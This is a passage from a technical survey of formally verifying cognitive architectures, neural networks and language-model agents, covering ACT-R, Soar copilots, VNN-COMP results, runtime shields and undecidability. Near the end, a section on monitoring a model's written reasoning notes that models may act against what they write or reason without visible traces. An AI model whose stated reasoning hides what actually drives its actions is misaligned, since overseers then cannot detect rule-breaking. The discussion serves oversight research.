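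They therefore used bounded model checking, which turns a fixed number of steps into one logical formula, with a separate set of variables for the state after each step. To look for an incorrect mental model, they added the condition that the memory is wrong at the end. They then gave the formula to a solver, which works in classical logic even though the model imitates human reasoning. Any solution describes a faulty run, and if there is no solution, no faulty run of that length exists.

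The solver proved in a fraction of a second that the model could not deadlock in its first six steps. But for one of the 16 pairs of premises, the model built the wrong row because a rule put the wrong variable in a slot. Langenfeld and colleagues had not known about the error, which they suspect came from copying and pasting. Careful modellers can therefore miss a mistake in a small set of rules they wrote themselves, though one model is too little evidence to tell how common such defects are in published research.

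### One automaton for each rule and each chunk

Six steps are enough for reading two premises, but many models run for longer. *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models* (Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski, 2019) removes the six-step limit by translating ACT-R into timed automata. A timed automaton is a diagram of locations joined by arrows, with clocks that control when the automaton may follow an arrow. Several automata can form a network, in which they run side by side and send each other signals. The model checker UPPAAL explores everything such a network can do.

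Every production rule and every chunk becomes an automaton, and others represent the modules. A cycle goes as follows:

1. The automaton that controls rule selection waits for the firing delay and then signals to all the rule automata.
2. Each rule automaton whose conditions are true marks its rule as ready.
3. The controlling automaton selects any one of the ready rules, and that rule's automaton carries out the actions.
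4. If an action requests a chunk, the memory automaton signals to all the chunk automata. After the retrieval delay, any one of the matching chunks goes into the buffer.

"Any one" means that the choice is nondeterministic, so UPPAAL follows every possibility.

To test how well this scales, they used a model that adds two numbers by counting up, and checked that every run ends with the right answer. The times are for an ordinary laptop.

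| Chunks in memory | Number added | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 165 | 0.29 s |
| 1,000 | 9 | 165 | 2.70 s |
| 100 | 99 | 2,931 | 2.5 s |
| 500 | 499 | 14,931 | 65.2 s |
| 1,000 | 999 | 29,931 | 254.8 s |

A version that stored its counting facts as 1,000 rules took 11.9 seconds. The spatial reasoning model has about 40 rules and learns fewer than ten chunks. UPPAAL proved in 146 milliseconds that this model never deadlocks, whatever two premises and conclusion it receives.

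These are good results for a tool that modellers would use while they work, but the addition model is an easy test. Each number has only one successor, so each request matches only one chunk. With no choice between chunks, adding a chunk and a counting step always adds exactly 30 states. The table therefore shows how verification scales with memory size and calculation length, but not with the number of choices, which is the usual cause of state explosion.

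Langenfeld and colleagues also translated the rules by hand, which could introduce further errors. Translators had no exact definition of ACT-R to work from, because its main description, in a book, is informal and the details depend on the official software. *A Formal Operational Model of ACT-R* (Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski, 2021) gives a mathematical definition in which each module and rule is a process with a fixed interface. It also outlines a proof that the timed automata and the processes can match each other's steps. The proof assumes a correct translation of each rule's conditions and each module's calculations, so it covers the framework but not the details of a particular model.

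### Why memory and learned preferences are hard to verify

The 2019 translation leaves out activation, forgetting and utilities. A request always succeeds if a matching chunk exists, however long ago the model last used it, and a rule that has nearly always failed is as likely to be considered as one that has always worked.

The usual formula for a chunk's activation, ignoring context and random noise, shows why these parts are hard:

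A = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the times since each use of the chunk, and *d* is the decay rate, usually 0.5. Suppose the child used a chunk 1, 4 and 25 seconds ago. The sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7, so the activation is about 0.53. Ten seconds later, if the child has not used the chunk again, the sum is about 0.74 and the activation is about −0.30. If the recall threshold is 0, the child has forgotten the fact.

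When activation is included, two states with identical buffers and chunks can differ in the age of every memory, so a model checker may never reach the same state twice. Like a BDI agent, an ACT-R model is harder to check the more of its history it keeps, and it keeps the time of every use of every chunk. Utilities raise the same problem because they depend on the past success of each rule. The activation formula also contains powers and a logarithm, whereas a timed automaton can only compare its clocks with fixed numbers. ACT-R normally adds random noise to activation, so the most informative result is often a probability.

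Langenfeld and colleagues (2018) avoided the formula by assuming that activation falls at a constant rate. The solver could then find a decay rate and threshold that let the spatial model process the second premise before the conclusion appeared. If the memory's initial activation was too low, the solver proved that no such values existed. But real activation drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so a straight line approximates it well only over a short period.

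Leaving out forgetting also weakens the proof that a model never deadlocks. If a model has no rule for failed recall, the omission will never make it get stuck under perfect memory, but the real model will get stuck the first time recall fails. Langenfeld and colleagues argue that errors found under perfect memory remain when activation is added, so modellers should fix those first. This advice is sensible as long as activation still allows the run in which the error occurs.

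They also mention that a small change to the chunk automata would allow occasional forgetting. A verifier could let any request fail at any time, which would cover every way a real memory might fail. It would also allow failures that could never happen, such as forgetting a fact a moment after learning it, so the checker would raise some false alarms. Such a model also couldn't predict how often people forget, which is what a psychologist wants to know.

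### When the order of rules matters

If two rules match at once, the modeller may want to know whether the result depends on which one fires. Suppose a child can work out 3 + 4 either by recalling the answer or by counting up from 3. Both methods give 7 if the child remembers correctly, but if the child remembers the answer as 8, recalling gives 8 and counting gives 7.

A model is confluent if it gives the same result whatever order its rules fire in. In *A Decidable Confluence Test for Cognitive Models in ACT-R*, Gall and Frühwirth (2017) give a test for this property. For every pair of rules, including each rule paired with itself, the test does the following:

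1. Construct the smallest states in which both rules can fire.
2. Fire each rule separately, which gives two new states.
3. Check whether further steps can bring the two back to the same state.

If the model always stops, checking these one-step splits is enough to show that all runs from the same starting point end in the same way. The modeller has to show separately that the model stops. A model has finitely many rules, so there are finitely many cases to check, and the test always gives an answer as long as the calculations inside the rules are decidable.

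Gall and Frühwirth obtained the test by translating ACT-R into Constraint Handling Rules, a programming language that already had one. The existing test was too strict because it also considered states that cannot occur in ACT-R, such as a buffer holding two chunks. They proved that a program can always recognise these states and that the test can safely ignore them.

The counting rule passes if each number has one successor. If the child is unsure whether 6 or 7 comes after 5, the rule fails, and the test produces a minimal example of how the runs diverge. The modeller then has to decide whether each divergence is a bug or intended, because people use different strategies and many ACT-R models let rules compete to reflect this. The test can also report differences that don't matter, because it distinguishes two chunks with the same content if they have different internal names.

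### A correct model of a false theory

These methods verify a model against a theory, which serves as the specification. This is an advantage over most cognitive systems, because psychologists who propose a theory have to make definite claims about how people think. But the theory may be false. If people actually solve the spatial problems by remembering the sentences, a model that always imagines the right row correctly implements a false theory.

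Only data from people can settle that. *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (2024) explains how to compare ACT-R models by their likelihood, which is the probability that a model gives to the responses people actually made. For example, suppose that one model predicts that a person will answer each question correctly with probability 0.8, and another predicts 0.6. The person gets the first eight questions right and the last two wrong. The likelihoods are:

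- 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067
- 0.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 0.0027

The data therefore favour the first model by about 2.5 to 1. Ten answers are weak evidence, but the ratio usually becomes more decisive with more data.

In ACT-R, a model's response times and memory errors depend heavily on activation. The proofs mostly leave activation out and cover the rules, while comparison with human data mainly tests the activation values. A psychologist needs both checks, because a model's passing one is only weak evidence that it would pass the other. Fixing the copy-and-paste error in the spatial model might even have worsened its fit to the human data. If so, the error had been hiding evidence against the theory.

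### Automated copilots in Soar

Soar also runs on production rules, but engineers have used it to build agents that perform tasks rather than imitate people. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes how it differs from ACT-R. Soar chooses between possible operators and reaches an impasse if it can't select one. It then sets up a smaller problem, solves it, and returns the result to the original problem. It can also save the result as a new rule, a process called chunking, which is unrelated to ACT-R's chunks.

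In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues chose Soar for an automated copilot partly because its rules are written in first-order logic, which they thought made the rules easier to verify. Bhattacharyya had already worked on a translator from Soar to UPPAAL, tested on a copilot of 15 rules that called out speeds during take-off and responded to an engine failure. If an engine fails below a certain speed, the crew should abandon the take-off, but above that speed there is no longer enough runway to stop.

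The team used UPPAAL to prove that the copilot responded correctly to an order to abandon the take-off. But when they tried to prove that the copilot would make its routine speed calls, UPPAAL reported that a variable had gone out of range. The variable was a counter that the designers had added because Soar treats a cycle in which nothing changes as an impasse. The counter avoided this by changing on every cycle, but it could grow without limit. The flight simulator had never revealed the fault because some event had always occurred before the counter grew too large.

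The 2021 copilot was for air taxis, and the human pilot always made the final decision. In one scenario, tall buildings made GPS unreliable. The copilot compared GPS with two other sensors, warned the pilot, and waited for the pilot to agree or disagree. In the other, a damaged vehicle blocked the landing pad, and the copilot suggested alternatives.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote a program to translate the agent for nuXmv, a model checker that can handle real numbers. For example, one Soar rule proposes the take-off operator if the aircraft is taking off, its flight mode is vertical and its throttle is below 0.9. In nuXmv this becomes one line in a list of cases that determine the next operator. They checked 24 properties in the GPS scenario and 26 in the landing scenario. They also had to describe how the aircraft moves, because otherwise nuXmv produced counterexamples in which the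 aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle.

Together with simulation and an analysis of the team's requirements, the work uncovered nine errors:

| Where the error was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the agent | 5 | The rules covered a throttle below 0.9 and above 0.9 but not exactly 0.9, and the throttle went past its maximum |
| Translation to nuXmv | 2 | Some variables were declared as whole numbers but used as real numbers |
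| Requirements for the agent | 1 | Misplaced parentheses affected which sensor the agent should recommend |
| Requirements for the pilot | 1 | The pilot's choice of landing site came one step too late |

The mistake about whole numbers was the most alarming, because it made nuXmv prove properties that should have failed. A likely explanation is that the model no longer had any possible runs, which would make every statement about all its runs trivially true. This resembles explosion, except that the contradiction was in the verifier's model rather than in the agent's beliefs. The team noticed because the proofs succeeded suspiciously quickly. Checking a property that ought to fail is an easy way to catch such mistakes.

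As a result, the team made the agent keep a copy of its last command, because it had been repeating commands while it waited for them to take effect. They also moved the comparison of sensor errors into the Soar agent and left only the calculations to other software. Another flaw was that the agent could recommend switching to a sensor without checking its reliability. The written requirements included that check, but the team had designed the agent in parallel with them, and the design no longer matched them.

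This is good evidence that model checking finds practical faults in Soar agents, but the translation covered only part of Soar. It supported two levels of priority between operators, and the agent did not learn. Davis describes a later stage of the project in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*. In that stage, the agent learned how early a pilot liked to be warned about a sensor, and the team proved all of its requirements again. In an undated poster, *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement. An agent would learn new rules offline and use them in operation only after UPPAAL had checked them.

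### Models of the pilot and the driver

The proofs about the air taxi's crew also relied on a "requirement" that the human pilot respond to every sensor warning. Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the word in quotation marks because nobody can impose a specification on a person. They suggest testing such assumptions with real pilots in a simulator, and enforcing some of them through the controls, for example by disabling the "abort landing" button when the aircraft isn't landing. The later stage of the project also analysed what happens if the pilot responds late.

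In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) consider people the hardest part of these systems to model. Engineers design the machine and can study its surroundings, but a pilot's performance depends on things like workload, trust and boredom, which are difficult to define or measure.

An ACT-R model can stand in for the person. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, use one to design automation that shares control of a car with its driver. Since the full ACT-R model is too complex to verify, they have a program learn a simpler version of it:

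1. The program feeds sequences of inputs to the simulated driver and records the responses.
2. From the responses, it constructs a finite automaton that would have behaved in the same way.
3. It compares the automaton with the simulated driver on many random sequences. If they differ, it uses the difference to improve the automaton and tries again.

A version of UPPAAL then treats driving as a game between the automation and the driver. It looks for a strategy the automation can use to keep the car safe for every driver action the automaton allows. If no such strategy exists, the automation needs more control over the car or more information about the driver.

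The automaton can't copy the ACT-R driver exactly, because ACT-R models can behave in ways that no finite automaton can. Hajnorouzi and colleagues therefore also test the strategy against the full ACT-R driver, and they plan to use any failures to improve the automaton. They had not yet applied this step in their case study, a simplified driving scenario, and the process is not guaranteed to finish. Random tests are also likely to miss rare behaviour, such as a driver looking away for several seconds just as the car ahead brakes. Even if the automaton captured everything the simulated driver does, the car would be safe only with real drivers who behave like the simulation.

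## Systems that learn and agents built on language models

A verifier checking a BDI agent, an ACT-R model or a Soar copilot starts from rules that somebody wrote, but a neural network has no such rules. It is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program changes until the formula gives good enough outputs on a large set of examples. Nobody picks an individual weight for a reason, so a verifier can't compare parts of the network with parts of a specification.

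It is also unclear what a network's internal states mean. A BDI agent's list of beliefs either includes "open" or does not, but a running network holds thousands or billions of intermediate numbers, none of which has to correspond to the door being open. Researchers can search for patterns that do, but a pattern may track several things at once. For example, Bertolazzi and colleagues found overlapping directions for "true" and "valid" in language models.

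The formula itself is exact, though, so a verifier can use ordinary mathematics to prove how a network's outputs depend on its inputs.

### Bounding the output of one neuron

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. One common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that a single neuron sets the hospital robot's braking force from its speed *s*, in metres per second, and its distance *d* from an obstacle, in metres:

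force = max(0, 2s − d + 1)

The robot must brake with a force of at least 1 whenever it is moving at 1 to 2 metres per second and an obstacle is within 1.5 metres. Tests can't cover every such speed and distance, because there are infinitely many. But the sum rises with speed and falls with distance, so two calculations are enough:

- Lowest value (slowest speed, greatest distance): 2 × 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 1.5
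- Highest value (fastest speed, no distance): 2 × 2 − 0 + 1 = 5

The force is always between 1.5 and 5, so the requirement holds. Suppose the robot keeps learning in service, and the weight on distance changes from −1 to −2. At a speed of 1 and a distance of 1.5, the sum is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, and the robot does not brake. The proof is still correct about the old neuron, but the robot no longer uses it. Engineers therefore have to freeze the weights or repeat the proof after every update.

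For a larger network, a verifier works through the layers in order and uses the bounds on one layer's outputs as the input ranges for the next. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the general formulas for a layer before ReLU:

- lower bounds = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
- upper bounds = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

Here *l* and *u* are the lowest and highest inputs, W⁺ holds the positive weights, W⁻ holds the negative ones, and *b* holds the constants.

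The interval method is fast, but it doesn't track how quantities are related. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes x₁ − x₂, so both results lie between −2 and 2. When the next layer adds them, the interval method gives a range of −4 to 4, although x₂ cancels out and the true range is −2 to 2. If the specification requires the sum to be at most 3, the method can't prove that it holds and returns "unknown". However, it never reports a false property as proved. CROWN, a method that gives tighter bounds, keeps each bound as a function of the original inputs, so it accounts for the cancellation.

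When the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem. It picks a neuron whose sum might be positive or negative, checks the two cases separately, and repeats this until every case has an answer. *n* undecided neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as is checking beliefs for consistency.

### What the tools prove, and for how large a network

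Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. They take an image that the network classifies correctly and try to prove that no small change to its pixels will alter the answer. This avoids having to define what a pedestrian or a cat looks like, which nobody knows how to do. But the proof covers only small changes to that image, so it does not show that the network will recognise a pedestrian in a different one.

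*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for one such network, which sorts small photographs into ten classes. The network classified 83.54% of the test images correctly. For 66.04% of them, the verifier proved that the network would stay correct if every colour value changed by at most 2 steps out of 255. The verifier ran out of time after 1,000 seconds on 6.58%.

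When the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can state more useful requirements. One set of problems in the competition concerns 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs describing the aircraft's situation. Another set concerns networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. The estimate must stay within an expected range for given sensor readings and move in the right direction as the readings change.

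Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition, whose main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Participants voted on which sets of problems to include, so this figure doesn't show how well the tool would do on a network from industry.

The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights and other parameters, and the smallest had about a hundred. The two image-classifying transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, had fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Their designers kept them shallow because transformers are hard to verify. Qwen3-235B, the language model from the Feynman test, has about 1,700 times as many parameters as the largest network and about three million times as many as either transformer.

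Memory is one practical limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that a single layer of 262,144 neurons with 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone, and the standard tools keep everything on one graphics processor. They divided the stored weights between two processors, which cut peak memory use by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. Dividing the calculations as well halved peak memory use but made the bounds much looser in deeper networks.

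Language models also lack a convenient range of inputs to check. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every possible text up to a given length. The verifier needs a set of texts defined by a rule, such as every order that fits a certain pattern.

One of the competition's problem sets avoids this difficulty by verifying only a small network that works on a language model's output. It has about 4,000 parameters and decides, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The language model first converts the question into 30 numbers. The designers generated many rewordings of each question, and the verifier tries to prove that the small network gives the right answer for every point in a box that contains them all. A successful proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box.

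Verifiers can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result for the winner, 94 for the tool in fourth place and 955 for an unfinished tool that came last. (These counts include claims of a counterexample without a valid one.) They recorded none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. To catch such faults, one set of problems uses networks with embedded logical formulas whose answers are known. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a running network rounds its numbers, so a property proved with a tiny margin may not hold in practice. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

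### Neural agents in an unpredictable environment

A network that controls a robot makes a sequence of decisions, and each one changes its next input. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives three reasons this makes proofs harder. The equations that describe the robot's surroundings are rarely exact, the proof has to cover any number of steps, and some networks learn by trial and error, so they have to be safe while they are learning.

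Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, represent an unpredictable environment by letting each action lead to several possible next states. They turn the network into a list of inequalities that a solver can handle. In the braking example, let the speed range from 0 to 2 and the distance from 0 to 3, so that the sum *z* lies between −2 and 5. The force *y* then satisfies:

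- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ 5δ
- y ≤ z + 2(1 − δ)

The variable δ can only be 0 or 1. Setting it to 1 forces y = z, and setting it to 0 forces y = 0, which are the two cases of ReLU. The verifier generates such inequalities for every neuron, adds others for the environment, and repeats them for each time step. The solver then searches for a run that violates the property. If the inequalities have no solution, there is no such run.

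In the first test, an agent had to cross a 3-by-3 grid of ice with two holes. Whenever it chose a direction, it might slip to the left or right instead. Its neural network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Verification showed that the agent would not fall into a hole in its first ten moves, however it slipped, but was not guaranteed to reach its goal in that time. The safety proof for ten moves took just under two minutes. From the sixth move on, each extra move roughly tripled the time, presumably because each move had three possible outcomes.

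The second test used nine small networks that give a pilot advice every second about climbing or descending. The aircraft started about 130 feet above another and was descending towards it. The test checked whether the two would stay more than 100 feet apart vertically. When the aircraft descended at 19.5 feet per second, they did for all ten seconds checked. At 22.5 feet per second, the solver found a counterexample in which the networks advised the pilot to climb every second, the pilot responded as gently as the model allowed, and the gap shrank to 97.7 feet after three seconds. This was not yet a near collision, because the aircraft were still 22 seconds from passing each other, but it gives engineers a specific case to examine.

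In the model, the pilot could choose from only three accelerations. A real pilot could choose anything in between, and the proof does not cover those choices.

Akintunde and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind, whether it will ever reach a given state. The question is decidable if the number of steps is fixed. Proofs that cover unlimited time are still possible for particular systems, and Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, find some by searching for an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system can never leave. For example, suppose a controller halves a robot's speed every second while a slope adds between 0 and 1 metre per second. If the speed is between 0 and 2 metres per second now, it will still be in that range a second later. A robot that starts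 at rest will therefore never exceed 2 metres per second.

They used this method on networks with memory that balance a pole on a moving cart. They proved that one network, with two layers of 16 neurons, will keep the pole balanced forever, and each check took less than 12 seconds. Another, with a single layer of 32 neurons, was much harder to check, and two of its four checks hit the 10,000-second limit. The proofs use a simplified version of the cart's physics because the solver can't handle sines and cosines.

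### A learned component inside a BDI agent

Networks of this size can steer a cart, but they are far too small for most tasks that need a cognitive system. Designers who want both proofs and the abilities of a larger network can combine that network with parts that a verifier can check.

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys agents that use learning for one or more steps of the BDI reasoning cycle. How much a verifier can still prove about such an agent depends on which steps use learning.

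Suppose a network looks at the hospital robot's camera images and adds "open" or "closed" to its beliefs. AJPF can consider every report the network might make at any time, as it does with other sensors, and prove that the robot never drives at a door it believes is closed. The proof doesn't check whether that belief is correct, which depends on the network. A proof of local robustness would help a little by showing that, for particular images, a slight change in the lighting can't flip the report.

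If the network instead chooses between plans, AJPF can treat it as free to choose any plan whose guard is true. A safety property proved this way holds however badly the network chooses. But a proof that the robot eventually delivers the medicine will probably fail, because the network might keep choosing a useless plan. If a language model writes new plans while the agent is running, someone has to check each plan before the agent uses it.

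Some developers drop explicit beliefs and goals because a language model performs well without them. Agiollo and Omicini consider this dangerous for software engineering. Dropping them also hinders verification, because AJPF then has no beliefs to check.

### Model checking a language model's plans

If a language model produces a plan in words, a verifier can translate the plan into a formal model and check that. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had language models do the translating. They used a simplified version of PlanBench, a collection of planning problems described in ordinary language, in which the only question was whether a given plan was valid. After seeing one worked example, the language model translated each problem in four steps:

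1. It turned each fact, such as "the door is open", into a yes-or-no variable.
2. It set the variables to their starting values.
3. It wrote each action as a change to the variables, with the conditions that must hold first.
4. It added a counter so that the actions would happen in the plan's order.

It also wrote the goal in temporal logic, as ◇goal. The model checker NuSMV then checked whether the plan reached the goal. For comparison, the same language models judged the plans directly.

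| Model | Method | Translations that could not be checked | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Translate and check | 34.61% | 52.06% |
| GPT-5 | Translate and check | 6.87% | 95.89% |
| GPT-4o | Judge directly | – | 80.37% |
| GPT-5 | Judge directly | – | 99.59% |

If the uncheckable translations count as failures, GPT-5's accuracy with the model checker falls to about 89%. Formal checking therefore made both models less accurate, and it took GPT-5 about three times as long. Most of GPT-5's errors were on the safe side because they rejected valid plans, and 99.44% of the plans that passed the check with its translations were valid.

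NuSMV proves only that the translated plan reaches the translated goal. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. For example, suppose the hospital robot plans to open the fire door, go through it and deliver the medicine. If the translation leaves out the condition that the door must be unlocked, NuSMV will approve a plan that fails when the door is locked. In a fixed setting such as a hospital, a person could write and check the conditions for each action once. The language model would then supply only the list of steps, leaving much less translation to trust.

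Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, guard against bad translations more thoroughly, though they check program code rather than plans. Language models propose what each part of a program requires and guarantees, and a bounded model checker tests every proposal. In one example, a function reads four bytes of memory from a given address:

1. The language model proposes that the function is safe as long as the address isn't empty.
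2. The checker finds a counterexample, an address with fewer than four readable bytes after it.
3. The system looks at the places where the program calls the function, and finds that none of them could supply such an address.
4. The language model proposes a stricter requirement, that four bytes must be readable.
5. The checker proves the function safe under that requirement, and each caller must now meet it.

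The system found confirmed defects in software that others had already tested heavily. This is better evidence for the approach than the PlanBench results, because developers can reproduce a defect themselves. When the system finds nothing, the result is weaker, because the search covers a limited number of loop repetitions and only the faults that a language model selected, and it assumes that code outside the program meets the stated requirements. Sun and colleagues treat a check with no conditions as inconclusive, which would catch some passes where nothing was tested.

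### Rules enforced at run time

Engineers can put a checkable program between a network and the world instead of proving that the network always chooses well. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes safety shields, which software generates from a specification in temporal logic. Unlike the cruise-control monitor, which could only report a problem, a shield prevents it by replacing an unsafe action that the network has chosen or by removing unsafe actions before the network chooses.

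A shield has to look ahead and rule out any action that could leave the hospital robot with no safe way to continue. Suppose the robot can slow down by at most 1 metre per second every second. From 2 metres per second, it needs 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. Waiting until the robot was about to touch a closed door would be too late, so the shield must forbid that speed within 2 metres of the door.

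A verifier can prove that the robot never breaks the rule, regardless of how the network behaves or how often it is retrained. This makes shields the best answer to the problem of continued learning. The proof assumes that the shield has correct information about the door and the robot's speed, that its model of the brakes is accurate, and that every command passes through it. The proof also doesn't show that the robot will get anything done. If the network doesn't learn that the shield replaced its action, it may keep proposing that action.

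The same arrangement suits an agent built on a language model, because the surrounding program already carries out the model's actions and can block them. A rule is easy to enforce when the agent has a short list of commands, such as "open the door" or "send a message to the ward", but much harder to enforce when the agent can write and run its own programs. A shield that blocks the command to delete a patient's record may still allow a program that overwrites the record with blanks.

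### Beliefs that drive choices, and reasoning that may not

A BDI agent's interpreter selects plans using the agent's beliefs, so the cruise-control agent cannot select its plan for accelerating once it loses the belief "safe". Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text does not necessarily list beliefs that determine their actions in the same way.

A language model's written reasoning is part of the text from which it computes its next words, so the reasoning can affect what the model does, but the model's design doesn't guarantee that it will. The model computes its action from the whole text, including the original request, and may already be likely to take a certain action before it writes any reasoning, so it can write that the door is locked and then drive at it. Plausible reasoning can also accompany a wrong answer, as with the two questions about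 the Ajay River. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

A verifier could still define B(locked) to mean "the model has written that the door is locked", and look for violations of this property:

□ (B(locked) → ¬drive)

A set of test runs without a violation would be only statistical evidence, and a model that never mentions locks would pass too.

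Researchers can test whether a statement in a model's written reasoning affects what the model does by editing the statement. If they change "locked" to "open" and the model still waits, the statement probably wasn't what made it wait. If the model now drives, the statement mattered in that case, but the model may also have relied on things it didn't write down. Written reasoning is therefore more useful for detecting problems than for ruling them out, since a model that writes nothing suspicious may still break a rule. If a model writes about getting around a rule, its operators have good reason to stop it.

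A designer can also build the agent so that its choices depend on what the language model writes. The model reads the camera images and messages and fills in a short form, marking each door "open", "locked" or "unknown". A BDI agent takes these entries as its beliefs and selects from plans that a person wrote. AJPF can then prove that the agent never drives at a door marked "locked", although the language model may still fill in the form wrongly. The agent can carry out only the plans its designer thought of, so it loses much of the flexibility that makes a language model attractive.

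## Arguments that verification is impossible, and the replies

The difficulties discussed so far still leave a verifier something to prove. Some critics go further and argue that verification is impossible, either for software in general or for anything as complicated as a mind. Their most rigorous argument comes from mathematical logic.

### No algorithm can check every program

In 1936 Alonzo Church proved that no algorithm can always decide whether first-order premises entail a conclusion. A program can search for a derivation, but if the conclusion doesn't follow, the search may go on forever, and there is no general way to tell whether a search that is still running will eventually succeed. Cherniak used this theorem against philosophers who assume that a rational agent can always work out what follows from its beliefs.

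Alan Turing proved a similar result in the same year: no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. If such an algorithm existed, someone could use it to write a program D that reads the text of any program, works out whether that program would halt when given its own text, and does the opposite. D would then halt on its own text if and only if it did not halt. This is a contradiction, so the algorithm cannot exist.

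Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends Turing's result to most properties a verifier wants to check. It applies to properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input, regardless of how the code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

For example, call a robot's program safe if it never outputs "drive" when its input is "door closed". Suppose that a checker could always tell whether a program is safe. To find out whether some program A halts on an input x, build a new program B that does the following:

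1. Whatever B's own input is, it first runs A on x.
2. If A halts, B outputs "drive".

If A halts on x, B outputs "drive" even when the door is closed, so B is unsafe. If A runs forever, B never outputs anything, so B is safe. The checker's verdict on B would therefore reveal whether A halts, but Turing proved that no algorithm can always determine this. The same construction works for any other property of this kind if, in step 2, B copies a program that differs from a silent program in whether it has the property.

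### An argument from arithmetic

Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, argue that Turing's theorem rules out a general solution because a specification may require a program to halt. They define a general solution as one that is automatic, always finishes, needs no flashes of insight, can handle programs that run at the same time, and uses resources that do not grow exponentially with the size of the software.

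They also show that testing cannot fill the gap. A program of 1,000 lines with a two-way branch every ten lines has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰. Even if each test took as long as light takes to travel one metre, testing every path would take about 10,000 times the age of the universe.

Engineers might simply avoid specifications about halting, so Symons and Horner offer a second proof that doesn't depend on Turing's theorem. It applies to any software that has to do arithmetic:

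1. The axioms of arithmetic are true under many interpretations. The ordinary whole numbers are one, and others include extra "numbers" larger than all of these. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, there are infinitely many interpretations with different structures.
2. A program satisfies the specification only if each of these interpretations corresponds to an interpretation of the program.
3. Nobody can assume that a correspondence exists without checking it, and each check takes at least some minimum time.
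4. Infinitely many checks would take forever.

A derivation in first-order logic covers all interpretations at once, because its conclusion is true under every interpretation that makes the premises true. The assumption that someone must check the interpretations one at a time is therefore mistaken, and it would rule out even a proof that 5 + 0 = 5.

Symons and Horner consider the related objection that nobody who asks for arithmetic means the strange interpretations. They reply with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which supplies a sentence G that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Adding G to the axioms gives one consistent theory, adding its negation gives another, and repeating the step gives infinitely many. They say all these theories have standard interpretations. But G is either true or false of the ordinary whole numbers, so those numbers cannot satisfy both the theory with G and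 the theory with its negation.

The second proof therefore fails, but its conclusion is true because it follows from Turing's theorem. Symons and Horner acknowledge that probably nobody working on verification has the goal they rule out. They also conclude that every approach is practical only for programs with fewer than about ten branches. That limit doesn't follow from either proof, and it conflicts with their report that model checkers have verified circuits with at least 10⁵⁰ states.

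### Why proofs are still possible

McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, dates one of the first proofs of a program's correctness, by Turing, to 1948. This is consistent with Turing's 1936 theorem, which rules out a single method for verifying all programs but does not rule out a proof about a particular one.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is automatic, accepts every program, always finishes and always gives the right verdict. Verification tools therefore lack at least one of these properties. PolySpace marks some code orange, meaning undecided. Theorem provers traditionally rely on a person to supply the ideas for the proof. Model checkers that explore every state accept only systems with finitely many states, which guarantees that the search ends.

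Every physical computer has a finite memory, so in principle all questions about real programs are decidable. This is little help in practice, because even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ possible states. A language model that reads a limited amount of text also has finitely many possible inputs, so the obstacle to verifying its answers is the number of inputs, not undecidability.

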